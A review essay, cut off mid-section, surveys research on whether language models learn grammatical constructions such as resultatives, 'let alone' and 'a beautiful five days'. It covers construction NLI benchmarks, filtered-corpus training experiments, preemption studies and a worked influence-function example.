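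Constructions range from nearly fixed phrases, such as "let alone", to patterns with no fixed words, such as the resultative in "He hammered the metal flat". A construction can also change how people understand the words in it. In "three rest stops ago", an example from *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025), "ago" turns a number of rest stops into a length of time. The paper contrasts constructions with algebraic rules, which work equally well with any input. People find some combinations of words more natural than others, partly because they have met similar ones more often. A model that does slightly worse with rare words may therefore still understand the construction, and it is useful to compare its drop in performance with people's.

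### Two meanings of "so happy that"

*Constructions Are So Difficult* (Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) compares sentences like "I was so happy that I cried" and "I was so happy that I was freed". The happiness causes the crying in the first sentence but results from being freed in the second. The dataset contains 323 sentences from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews, including 111 pairs in which the same adjective appears in two different constructions.

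"I was so happy that I was freed" entails the same sentence without "so", "I was happy that I was freed". But "I was so happy that I cried" does not entail "I was happy that I cried", because the shorter sentence makes the crying a reason for the happiness.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered fewer than 10% of the "cried" items correctly and about 90% of the "freed" items. A model that nearly always answers "entailment" would get both scores, so the 90% is not evidence that the models understood the "freed" sentences. The word-overlap shortcut is a likely reason for this pattern, because the hypothesis is the premise with one word missing.

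Llama 2 did have some information about the direction of cause. When Zhou and colleagues split each sentence in two and asked whether the second part caused the first, Llama 2 correctly answered "yes" for 82% of the "freed" sentences and "no" for 71% of the "cried" sentences. A model can evidently distinguish two constructions in one task and fail to use the distinction in another, so a wrong answer to an inference question doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

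### Eight constructions and their lookalikes

Scivetti and colleagues built a broader test in 2025. They searched collections of real English text for examples of eight common constructions with less usual wording, and used templates to write the hypotheses. One template for the resultative is "The [verb]-ing did not cause [object] to become [adjective]". For the hammering sentence, it gives "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat", which contradicts the original. The table shows one item for each construction.

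| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resultative | The jackhammer pounded us deaf. | We were completely deaf before the jackhammer pounded. | Contradiction |
| Caused motion | I threw the stone across the river. | I caused the stone to move across the river by throwing it. | Entailment |
| Intransitive motion | I ran around the track. | I ran, staying in one place. | Contradiction |
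| Conative (action aimed at something) | I sipped at the Heineken. | The Heineken was not the target of my sipping. | Contradiction |
| Causative "with" | Freshly ground coffee beans filled the room with a seductive, earthy aroma. | The room did not contain a seductive, earthy aroma. | Contradiction |
| "Way" | I yawned my way back to the Narrow Neck. | I traveled back to Narrow Neck without yawning. | Contradiction |
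| "Let alone" | Such an attitude failed to produce competent screenwriters, let alone exciting ones. | An attitude that produces exciting screenwriters can also produce competent ones. | Entailment |
| "The more … the more" | The more they work, the more I will pay them. | Increasing the amount they work will increase the amount I pay them. | Entailment |

The main set has 435 items. Another 99 items use lookalikes, which have the same word order as one of five constructions in the main set but a different meaning. For example, "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" looks like a resultative but is a depictive, because "alive" describes the scholars when the emperor buried them, not a result of the burying. The hypothesis that the burying caused the scholars to become alive therefore contradicts the sentence.

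Other lookalikes include "They're listening to the same podcast", which has the same form as a sentence about moving to a place, and "I use a mouse with my left hand", which has the same form as "Samsung flooded the market with advertising".

The table gives accuracy without any examples in the prompt. Guessing among the three labels would score about 0.33.

| | Eight constructions | Lookalikes |
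|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| o1 (preview version) | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Humans | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Scivetti and colleagues concluded that the models can apply the meaning of a common construction to new words, but also apply it to sentences that only look like that construction. One of GPT-4o's mistakes fits this explanation well. Given "I bought the apples fresh", it called "The apples were completely fresh before I bought them" a contradiction, which would be correct if buying the apples had made them fresh.

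### What the drop shows

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 30 points on the lookalikes and o1's by 44, compared with 7 for humans. Scivetti and colleagues attribute the models' drop to the fact that the lookalikes are less established patterns, with no single common version to learn from. But they couldn't count the constructions in the training data and only assumed that the lookalikes were rarer.

Some examples make that assumption doubtful. "Listening to" is a very common combination in English, and "I threw the stone across the river", from the main set, is hardly creative. Many of the premises also came from the web, so the models may have trained on them, though probably not on the hypotheses, which were written from templates.

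The lookalike items also differ from the main set in their hypotheses, which are often strange because they apply the meaning of the wrong construction. In one item, the premise is that a man hit a lamp with his head, and the hypothesis is that he caused the lamp to contain his head.

The labels can also be harder to choose. The answer key lists "He changed locations by speaking" as a contradiction of "He spoke to the workers on the street corner". A strict reader might call it neutral, since the premise doesn't say whether he moved. A model that answered "neutral" for that reason would be marked wrong even though it hadn't confused the two constructions.

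Asking GPT-4o to work step by step lowered its accuracy on the lookalikes from 0.58 to 0.43 but left it almost unchanged on the main set. The reasoning model o1 also did worse than GPT-4o on the lookalikes. Too strict a reading might explain these results. Counting how many of the wrong answers were "neutral" would test this.

The gap between GPT-4o and o1 may also be partly noise. With 99 items, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. When Scivetti and colleagues put three examples in the prompt and tried seven wordings of the instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy on the lookalikes ranged from 0.46 to 0.57.

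The human scores measure agreement among the paper's authors. For the main set, they revised hypotheses until they agreed on 90% of the items, so the procedure partly guaranteed the 0.90. The 0.83 for lookalikes is how often a second author agreed with the original labels. This agreement shows that informed readers can find the answer to most items, but people who had not helped design the test might score lower.

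Despite these problems, the results are good evidence that a model can score high on common constructions without being able to tell them from their lookalikes. They are much weaker evidence that unfamiliarity causes the failure. A better test would include common and rare examples of both patterns, including familiar depictives such as "He ate the fish raw." If a model failed on familiar depictives as often as on rare ones, the problem would be the meaning of the pattern or the form of the question, not how often the words appeared together in its training data.

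### Teaching models the constructions

In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) tested whether the models simply needed practice with this kind of question. They generated a large dataset, ConTest-NLI, that covers the same eight constructions. For each construction, no verb in the test portion appears in the training portion. They fine-tuned two small models on ConTest-NLI and then tested them on Scivetti and colleagues' items. Instead of fine-tuning GPT-4o, they put three ConTest-NLI examples in its prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

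| Model | Eight constructions: before | After | Lookalikes: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 66 | 33 | 39 |
| Mistral 8B | 49 | 63 | 36 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 91 | 64 | 65 |

Training helped with the eight constructions but hardly at all with the lookalikes. Llama's 6-point gain on the lookalikes is about six more correct answers. Mackintosh and colleagues concluded that the models rely on surface cues and don't acquire a construction's general meaning.

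The experiment doesn't establish that, because the training data covered resultatives, in which the adjective describes a result, but not depictives, in which it doesn't. The model therefore had no examples from which to learn the difference. The data may also have taught it surface cues. One of the researchers checked 100 items and found that 94 had the correct label, but many entailed hypotheses nearly repeated the premise, and many contradictions depended on a single opposite word. Training on matched pairs such as "hammered the metal flat" and "bought the metal flat", then testing with new verbs, would show whether models can learn the distinction.

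### A newer model, and words with no meaning

GPT-4o and o1-preview both date from 2024, so their scores don't describe current models. *CxMP* tests a newer model, GPT-5, on nine constructions. Given "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", for example, a model has to prefer "The one who received the receipt is Nancy" to the same sentence ending in "Gianna". GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions accurately, but Llama 3.1 70B still had trouble with some of them.

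The result suggests considerable progress, but a version of GPT-5 also wrote the test sentences, and the researchers kept only the items that a language model had judged consistent. The items may therefore suit GPT-5 unusually well. A majority of people agreed with the intended answer on 96.65% of a sample of items, but on only 68% of the conative ones. The benchmark has no depictives, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would avoid the mistake about the fresh apples.

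For four of the constructions, the researchers also replaced the content words with invented ones. In an earlier experiment, people had inferred the expected kinds of meaning from sentences such as "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". With the invented words, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy dropped markedly, to slightly above chance. The model therefore needed help from the ordinary words for most of its correct answers, and the pattern alone helped it only a little.

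Invented words rule out memorised sentences, but they also remove information that people use. In "She gorped the blickit moopy", the blickit may have become moopy or may have been moopy already, and nobody can tell which without knowing what "gorp" means. A test of whether a model can choose between two constructions therefore needs real words in unfamiliar combinations.

### Counting the phrase and comparing it with "or"

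Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, studied "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind" in sentences like "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". They measured how rare these phrases are instead of assuming it. In the training data of the open model OLMo 3, "let alone" occurs about 4,300 times per billion tokens and "never mind" about 800 times. These counts can mislead because a phrase may also have other uses. In samples of 100 from a large collection of American English, every "let alone" was an example of the construction, but only 31 uses of "never mind" were.

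The sentence about rocks implies that lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one. A model could know that without understanding "let alone", so the researchers compared each sentence with a version that uses "or": "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one". For each version, they calculated

Δ = surprisal of "Lifting a tiny rock is harder than lifting a huge one" − surprisal of the same sentence with "easier".

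Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the sentence, so a larger Δ means a stronger preference for "easier". If Δ is 4 after "let alone" and 3 after "or", general knowledge accounts for 3 and the construction adds 1. The item counts as correct because 4 is greater than 3.

The test also includes reversed sentences, such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one". This example implies that the huge rock is easier to lift than the tiny one, so understanding the construction should move the model toward a statement that is false in the real world.

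Of the 36 models tested, several of modest size were sensitive to both the form and the meaning of these phrases, including some with fewer than 400 million parameters. Models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters failed every test of meaning. During training, models learned where the phrases can grammatically occur before they learned what the phrases mean. Early on, their choices often followed what is typical in the world rather than what the construction implies.

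This is better evidence of sensitivity to meaning than a plain accuracy score, because neither general knowledge nor a general preference for "easier" can explain a difference between "let alone" and "or". But even a very small shift in the right direction counts as a success, so after the sentence about the huge rock, a model could pass and still give a higher probability to the statement that tiny rocks are easier to lift. Training models on data without a construction is another way to find out what they need to learn it.

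### Replacing ordinary words with synonyms

Familiar wording can matter even in ordinary constructions. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) replaced the nouns and verbs in existing test items with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. They call this a lexical invariance test because the correct answer should stay the same. They used four open models with searchable training data and confirmed that the synonyms were generally less common in that data than the original words.

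The table shows accuracy in percent for OLMo 7B. On all four tasks, the model chooses between two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Original words | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.0 | 65.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 89.7 | 76.0 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 94.7 | 83.1 |

Ruzzetti and colleagues found that the synonyms caused larger relative losses on most tasks that need world knowledge than on tests of grammar. For example, OLMo 7B lost almost the same number of percentage points on PIQA as on subject–verb agreement, but that was half of its above-chance performance on PIQA and only about a third on subject–verb agreement.

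Some of the loss on the grammar tasks probably comes from awkward or badly chosen synonyms. Subject-verb agreement doesn't depend on which noun is chosen, so a model that has learned the grammar should lose little. A small language model rated about 95% of a sample as keeping its meaning, but a sentence can keep its meaning and still sound odd. Having people answer both versions would show how much of the drop comes from odd wording.

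The researchers also counted how often the seven-token sequences in the answer options occurred in the training data. On PIQA, accuracy differed by up to 20% between items whose correct option had a larger advantage in familiarity and the other items. Whether a model could complete an item word for word did not predict whether it would answer correctly. Familiar phrases can therefore help a model that has not stored the test item, and a check for stored items would miss this effect.

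### Nested clauses about improbable events

A model can also answer correctly because the event a sentence describes is plausible. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", it can work out who chased whom from the grammar, or it can rely on dogs chasing cats more often than the reverse. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tried to separate these two methods with CenterBench, a set of 9,720 questions about 360 sentences, each with one to six nested clauses. Half the sentences describe plausible events, as in "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". In the other half, each noun is given an action that belongs to something else, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied".

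Such deeply nested sentences are rare in ordinary writing, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them. The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's percentage accuracy on the easiest questions, which ask what something did or who acted on it.

| Nested clauses | No reasoning: plausible | No reasoning: implausible | With reasoning: plausible | With reasoning: implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
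| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Without reasoning, Claude's accuracy depended much more on plausibility as the sentences became more complex. Reasoning almost removed the difference on these questions, but on medium-difficulty questions with six nested clauses, Claude still scored 13 points lower on implausible sentences even with reasoning.

The paper reports median gaps between plausible and implausible sentences of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.6 for DeepSeek-V3, all without reasoning. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's averages. Claude's gap was under 10 points in 14 of the 18 combinations of question difficulty and number of clauses. On questions about an event's consequences, the three models together did slightly better on implausible sentences. The large gaps are mostly on easy questions about complex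 sentences.

Implausibility may not explain all of that effect either. The implausible sentences contain many more verbs with prepositions, such as "pedaled past" and "whistled at", and a string like "pedaled past whistled at taxied" is hard to split into its three verbs even if the events make sense. Madhusudan and colleagues accept that their change also breaks common word associations, but argue that those associations are part of plausibility. A cleaner test would keep the same verbs and swap only the nouns, as in "The dog that the cat chased meowed".

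They also tested people, but with only one sentence per condition and three people per sentence. People did better on plausible sentences at some levels of complexity and on implausible ones at another. With so little data, these differences could easily be due to chance, so they aren't good evidence that people handle implausible sentences differently from models.

### Tests that confirm constructions nobody uses

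A test of constructions can also find knowledge that isn't there. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, collected 100 sentences for each of five ordinary sentence types, such as passives. They invented names like "the Pristine Exemplar construction", gave GPT-4 one example sentence and six others of the same type, and asked it to pick the three that were instances of the named construction. No such construction exists, so nothing in the grammar separates three of the sentences from the others.

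GPT-4 nearly always picked three anyway, and it tended to group the same sentences together regardless of the name or example. By the researchers' measure, its choices were 90% to 95% consistent. A linguist who believed in the Pristine Exemplar construction could have taken this consistency as confirmation.

A second experiment used the internal activations of Pythia 1.4B, a small open model. Dunn and Eida used an algorithm to try to divide the sentences of each type into two clusters, grouping sentences with similar activations, then trained a probe (a small classifier) to tell the clusters apart. The algorithm found two clusters in nine of ten cases, and the probe scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same method scored only 0.79 to 0.93 at distinguishing the five real sentence types.

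The title overstates this evidence. Suppose you sort 100 sentences by length and call the longer half construction A. A classifier given the lengths will identify construction A almost perfectly, but only because you defined it by length. The probe had a similar advantage because the clusters came from the same activations it used. GPT-4 may have chosen sentences by topic or some other feature, since the prompt required it to choose three. The experiments show that these tests can confirm a false hypothesis, but not that the models learned extra constructions.

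The control needed here is a decoy, a distinction that doesn't exist in the language but is tested in exactly the same way as the real one. The researcher has to choose it without looking at the model's activations or answers, for example by dividing sentences of one type at random, and then test it on new sentences. If the real distinction scores 0.90 and decoys score 0.88, the 0.90 is almost no evidence about grammar.

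Inference questions are less vulnerable, because the model has to infer what follows from a sentence, not just put it in a group. They still need comparison sentences that lack the meaning under test, such as the "or" sentences or the depictives. If a model accepts "the action caused the state" for 90% of resultatives and 60% of depictives, only the 30-point difference is evidence that it distinguishes the two constructions. A model that accepted the hypothesis for 90% of both would have the same accuracy on resultatives, but there would be no evidence that it had recognised the construction.

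## Removing a grammatical pattern from the training data

Tests with rare wording depend on how rare the wording was in training, which outsiders usually have to guess. Controlled training, also called "controlled rearing" or "filtered pretraining", avoids this problem. A researcher deletes every instance of a grammatical pattern from a collection of text, trains a new model on the rest, and tests whether the model handles the pattern. If it does, memorised instances can't be the cause, because the model never trained on any.

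A model that passes must have learned from something else in the text. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) describes how linguists distinguish direct from indirect evidence. Direct evidence for a pattern is an instance of it, while indirect evidence is other sentences from which a learner can infer that the pattern is acceptable.

### "A beautiful five days"

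English normally puts the number before the adjective, as in "five beautiful days", and doesn't allow "a" before a plural noun. "A beautiful five days" breaks both rules but is still acceptable. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tested whether a model could learn this pattern without any examples of it.

The researchers used the BabyLM corpus, a collection of about 100 million words designed to match the amount of language a person might encounter while growing up. A program searched it for the pattern's sequence of parts of speech. To see what the program missed, the researchers compared its results by hand with those of a much looser search. In the final check, the program found 17 of 18 instances and missed one that contained a typo. It found 2,448 instances in the whole corpus, about 0.02% of the utterances. The researchers deleted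 these, repeated some of the other text to keep the amount of training the same, and trained small models on the result.

The test had 2,027 sentences that people had rated above 7 out of 10 for acceptability and that did not occur in the corpus. Each came with four faulty versions:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | a beautiful five days |
| Order swapped | a five beautiful days |
| No article | beautiful five days |
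| No adjective | a five days |
| No number | a beautiful days |

A plain comparison of probabilities would favour short phrases and common words. Misra and Mahowald therefore scored each phrase as

(1/n) × log(p_model / p_words),

where n is the phrase's length in tokens, p_model is the probability the model gives it after the preceding text, and p_words is its probability from word frequencies alone. Suppose that the acceptable phrase has four tokens, log p_model is −20 and log p_words is −32. Its score is 12/4 = 3. The swapped version has the same words, so log p_words is again −32, and if log p_model is −22 the score is 2.5.

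An item counts as correct only if the model scores the acceptable phrase higher than each of the other four versions. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the acceptable one first 20% of the time. This is a fairer baseline than the 6.25% that Misra and Mahowald give, because their figure, one half to the fourth power, treats the four comparisons as independent.

Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right, while those trained without the pattern got 47%. Memorised instances of the pattern can't explain the 47%, because those models never saw any, though they may explain some of the roughly 23 points that the examples added. Simple models that predict each word from the one or three words before it got 0%, even with the full corpus.

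The researchers also replaced every instance of the pattern with a scrambled version, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus scored only 37% on the scrambled pattern and 43% on the real one, even though the real one was absent from their training data. Something in the rest of the corpus evidently helps models learn the real pattern but not the scrambled one.

The filter may have missed a few instances. If it found 17 in every 18, about 144 remained. To test whether missed instances matter, Misra and Mahowald trained models with 300 scrambled instances in the corpus and found almost no effect. But they also found that scrambled patterns are hard to learn even from thousands of examples, so a model might learn more from a few hundred real ones. The hand check is better evidence that the filter missed too few instances to matter.

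### What the models learned from instead

Misra and Mahowald looked for the indirect evidence by removing other patterns along with the target pattern and measuring how far the scores of the acceptable phrases fell.

| Also removed | Instances | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases like "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large fall |
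| Those phrases, plus amounts treated as singular, as in "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large fall |
| Text that makes adjectives more common than numbers after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large fall |
| The same amount of text, chosen at random | 571,874 | Smaller fall |

Phrases like "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time" treat several things as one unit, as "a beautiful five days" does, so learning from them is a form of generalisation. The fourth row looks more like a spurious cue. In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, so a model can reject "a five beautiful days" and "a five days" because a number follows "a". This cue wouldn't help the model reject the other two faulty versions, so it can't explain the whole result. But a model can pass part of a test this way without having memorised instances or learned the pattern.

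Removing the related patterns did less harm when the target pattern stayed in the corpus. Models also generally gave higher scores to new instances after training on 1,224 examples with varied words than on 1,224 that repeated the same words.

Other work had already applied the method to more common grammatical patterns. In *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues built separate filtered corpora for fifteen phenomena, including agreement, reflexive pronouns and passives. One filter removed sentences in which a prepositional phrase follows the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are here", and they tested whether a model trained without such sentences would still prefer "are" to "is". They trained both transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type that processes text one word at a time. The transformers were better at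 predicting ordinary text, but the two types did about equally well on the grammatical tests. Both could handle much of what the filters had removed, so the ability to generalise from indirect evidence is evidently not limited to transformers.

The same holds for some preferences between two acceptable forms. English speakers can say "gave her the book" or "gave the book to her", and tend to put the shorter phrase first. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) reports that models trained without either form still developed preferences based on length, although direct examples also affected their preferences.

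### Learning the form but not the meaning

All these tests measure which string of words a model assigns a higher probability. A model could prefer "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days" without understanding either phrase. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested form and meaning separately on models trained on the BabyLM corpus, where "let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times.

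The test of form used three changes that are grammatical with "and" but not with "let alone". The first removed the negation ("I could lift the blue crate let alone the red crate"), the second joined two full clauses ("I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone I couldn't lift the red crate"), and the third moved the phrase to the front ("It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that I couldn't lift"). A model passed an item if the change lowered the sentence's score more with "let alone" than with "and", whichever colour came first. The test of meaning required the model to infer from "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" that the red crate is heavier. Guessing would give 25% on every test.

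| Removed from training | Negation | Full clauses | Fronting | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| "Let alone" and three similar phrases | 91.9% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| Also "more than" and "less than" | 84.9% | 92.1% | 88.9% | 11.2% |
| Every sentence with "let" | 71.8% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Every sentence with "let" or "alone" | 62.9% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 6.4% |

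The models passed most of the tests of form even without training on the phrase, but they failed the test of meaning even after training on it. A model that favours one colour gets one order right and the other wrong, which fails the item, so scores below 25% don't mean that the models understood the phrase backwards. The measured preferences were also close to zero.

The model in the last row serves as a control. It never encountered "let" or "alone", so it can't know anything about "let alone", yet it passed 62.9% of the negation items. Scivetti and colleagues suspect that "and" is slightly less natural after a negation, which would help any model pass. The negation scores are therefore weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than the scores on the other two tests, which don't have this problem. Those two tests suggest that the models relied on what they had learned about "let" and "alone"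 in other sentences.

GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, got 94% on the meaning items when asked directly, so the items are answerable. This result fits Scivetti and colleagues' 2026 comparison of "let alone" with "or", in which only models with more training data passed.

Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, tested eight existing models from a competition that limits training data to 100 million words. They hid a word and recorded the probability that each model gave it. One test used phrases such as "day upon day", in which both nouns must be the same. The best model gave the hidden noun an average probability of 81% in phrases that never occurred in its training data. It can't have memorised those phrases, though it may have trained on the same pattern with other nouns. A version trained on a tenth as much text averaged 18%.

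That pattern needs no particular noun, so a model can learn to copy the other noun. Models seem to need more direct exposure to learn fixed wording. The best model gave "let" and "alone" about 94% each in "let alone", but gave the two words of "much less" only 62% and 52%. "Much less" occurred more often in its training data, 765 times compared with 439 for "let alone", but it was used like "let alone" in only about 100 of those cases. The rest were ordinary comparisons such as "worked much less than Mary".

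The same model could also distinguish "I was so happy that I cried" from "I was so happy that I was freed", the kind of pair on which GPT-4 had failed in inference questions. The model scored 93.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But the test measured only how strongly the rest of the sentence predicts the word "so", and the model didn't have to identify what the happiness caused.

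### Why models avoid some forms

A model's training text contains examples of what people say but usually doesn't identify what they don't say. English speakers say "Dad boiled the water" but not "Mom laughed the baby". A model can't memorise the absence of the second sentence the way it memorises a sentence in its training text, so if it avoids the second sentence, something else must make that sentence improbable.

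Linguists have two main proposals for how people learn that a verb can't be used in a particular pattern. In preemption, a competing form with nearly the same meaning counts as evidence against the missing one. Each time someone says "Mom made the baby laugh", the learner has a reason to think that "Mom laughed the baby" is wrong. In entrenchment, every use of the verb counts as evidence against the missing form, including "The baby laughed".

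Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested preemption by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sentences with verbs like "donate". People say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books". The measure was

ΔS = surprisal of the unconventional form − surprisal of the conventional form,

averaged per word, so a larger ΔS means a stronger preference for the conventional form. It started at about 0.9 bits for the ten verbs under test.

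| Change in the fine-tuning data | Change in ΔS |
|---|---|
| Conventional form three times as common | +0.73 bits |
| Both forms equally common | −0.43 bits |
| Unconventional form three times as common | −0.29 bits |
| Control verbs, balanced data | +0.03 bits |

Preferences followed the frequencies in all three cases. Guo and colleagues took the larger effect of adding conventional forms as a sign of preemption, since an established form should suppress its rival more than the rival suppresses it. But they acknowledge that the original training data already favoured the conventional forms, which could explain the larger effect.

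*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) points out a more basic problem with the measure. Suppose the conventional form has a surprisal of 5 bits and the unconventional one 6, so ΔS is 1. If fine-tuning on conventional sentences lowers the first surprisal to 4.3 and leaves the second at 6, ΔS rises to 1.7. The model would appear to avoid "donated the library the books" more strongly, even though that sentence is as probable as before.

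Wang and colleagues therefore measured only the surprisal of the incorrect form, and trained models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children. For each of six verbs, they compared two versions of the corpus. They removed uses like "made me laugh" from the first, and an equal number of other uses of the verb from the second. "Tommy laughed Mary" was generally less probable for models trained on the first version, whereas preemption predicts that it should be more probable, because the evidence against it is gone. "Made me laugh" seems to have made "laughed me" more probable, perhaps because verbs like "boil" allow both forms and the models learned to treat the two as related.

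Few sentences were removed for some verbs. Only 15 of the 724 uses of "smile" were of the relevant kind, so the results for that verb can't show much. When the researchers removed sentences with "made me laugh" and similar phrases for all verbs, 7,452 in total, the incorrect forms did become slightly more probable, as preemption predicts. They also applied Guo and colleagues' type of measure to their own models, and three of the six verbs appeared to show preemption, although the probabilities of the incorrect sentences had changed in the opposite direction from what preemption predicts.

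### Invented words, and whether the studies conflict

In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing models extend such restrictions to new words. People say "the sleeping cat" and "the cat that was asleep", but avoid "the asleep cat". They also avoid putting "afraid" and similar adjectives before a noun. The researchers asked models to choose whether to put the adjective before the noun or after "that was". They repeated the test with invented words, such as "asneld" in place of "asleep" and "blelming" in place of "sleeping". The table shows how often the models put the adjective before the noun.

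| | Like "asleep" | Like "sleeping" | "Asneld" type | "Blelming" type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |

People avoided putting the "asneld" words before the noun, though less strongly than with real words. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini, the restriction almost disappeared. GPT-5.4's 10-point difference in the wrong direction is only four answers out of 40, so it isn't evidence of a reversed rule. The human figures come from an earlier experiment in which people produced sentences themselves, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. When asked directly, the models could nearly always identify which invented words belonged with "asleep", but they didn't apply the restriction to those words.

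Results for invented verbs were less clear. People say "pulled the trailer to me" but not "pulled me the trailer". After several sentences that used a new verb for moving things, GPT-5.4 chose the second form 20% of the time, compared with 32.5% for verbs that meant giving or selling. GPT-4o-mini also chose it less often for verbs of moving, but most of the other models showed little or no difference. Bonial and colleagues don't count this restriction as preemption, because a speaker could infer it from the verb's meaning.

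Their results don't contradict those of Guo and colleagues. The fine-tuned GPT-2 had trained on sentences with the verbs being tested, whereas no model had trained on a sentence with "asneld". Guo and colleagues also found that verbs they hadn't targeted barely changed (+0.02 bits). Both sets of results fit a model that learns restrictions word by word. Such a model could avoid "the asleep cat" because "asleep" so rarely comes before a noun, without a general rule for such adjectives.

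Guo and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues about what the fine-tuning result means. The result shows that a model's relative preference between two forms follows their relative frequency, but not that a common form makes the competing form less acceptable (preemption). Wang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on preemption because it measures the competing form directly and controls what the model learns from the start. But it covers one type of error in one small corpus, and preemption might still emerge with other constructions or more data.

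### From small models to large ones

Controlled training shows what a model can learn without direct examples, but not how a commercial model learned it. A model trained on trillions of words may have memorised thousands of phrases like "a beautiful five days", even if a small model can learn the construction without them. A small model's failure also doesn't reliably predict that a larger one will fail, as GPT-4.1's success with "let alone" shows.

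Repeating the experiments on a leading model would be impractical because it would mean training the model many times. Wang and colleagues trained 60 models just to compare six verbs separately, using five random starting points for each version of the corpus. Each model had only 115 million parameters and took about an hour and a half to train on one graphics processor. Researchers also have to guess in advance which related patterns to remove. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies influence functions to grammatical generalisation. These functions offer a way to search for the relevant training sentences without guessing first.

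## Tracing an answer to training sentences

Training data attribution tries to identify the training examples whose removal would have changed a model's answer. For the hammering item, one near-copy with a large effect would suggest memorisation, while thousands of different resultatives with small effects would suggest something more general. Researchers estimate these effects from a single trained model to avoid retraining it for every example. They usually use influence functions, a statistical method from the 1970s that Koh and Liang brought to machine learning in 2017.

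### The estimate with one parameter

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is the log-odds it gives "entailment" for any resultative. Its probability of "entailment" is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The training data has ten resultative pairs, eight of them labelled "entailment". An example's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives its label. Training minimises the average loss, so p ends up at 0.8. Estimating the effect of removing one of the eight takes three steps.

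1. **The gradient of the training example, g.** This is how fast the example's loss changes as θ rises. For an example labelled "entailment", it is p − 1 = −0.2.
2. **The curvature, H.** At the end of training, the ten gradients add up to zero. Removing one example upsets that balance, and θ has to move to restore it. The curvature is how fast the average gradient changes as θ moves, here p(1 − p) = 0.16. With N = 10 examples, θ moves by about g/(N × H) = −0.2/1.6 = −0.125.
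3. **The gradient of the answer, q.** This is how fast p changes with θ, which is also 0.16 here. The estimated change in p is −0.125 × 0.16 = −0.02.

In general, for an answer f and a training example i,

f(without i) − f(with i) ≈ (1/N) × q × H^(−1) × g_i.

Retraining on the other nine examples gives p = 7/9, a fall of 0.022, which is close to the estimated 0.02. If one of the two exceptions is removed instead, the formula predicts a rise of 0.08, and the true rise is 0.089. The estimated effect is four times as large for an exception because the model fits it badly, which makes its gradient larger.

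In a real network, g and q have one entry for each parameter, and H has one for each pair of parameters. A sentence gets a large score if a parameter change that improves the model's fit to that sentence, corrected for curvature, also changes the answer.

### What the approximations give up

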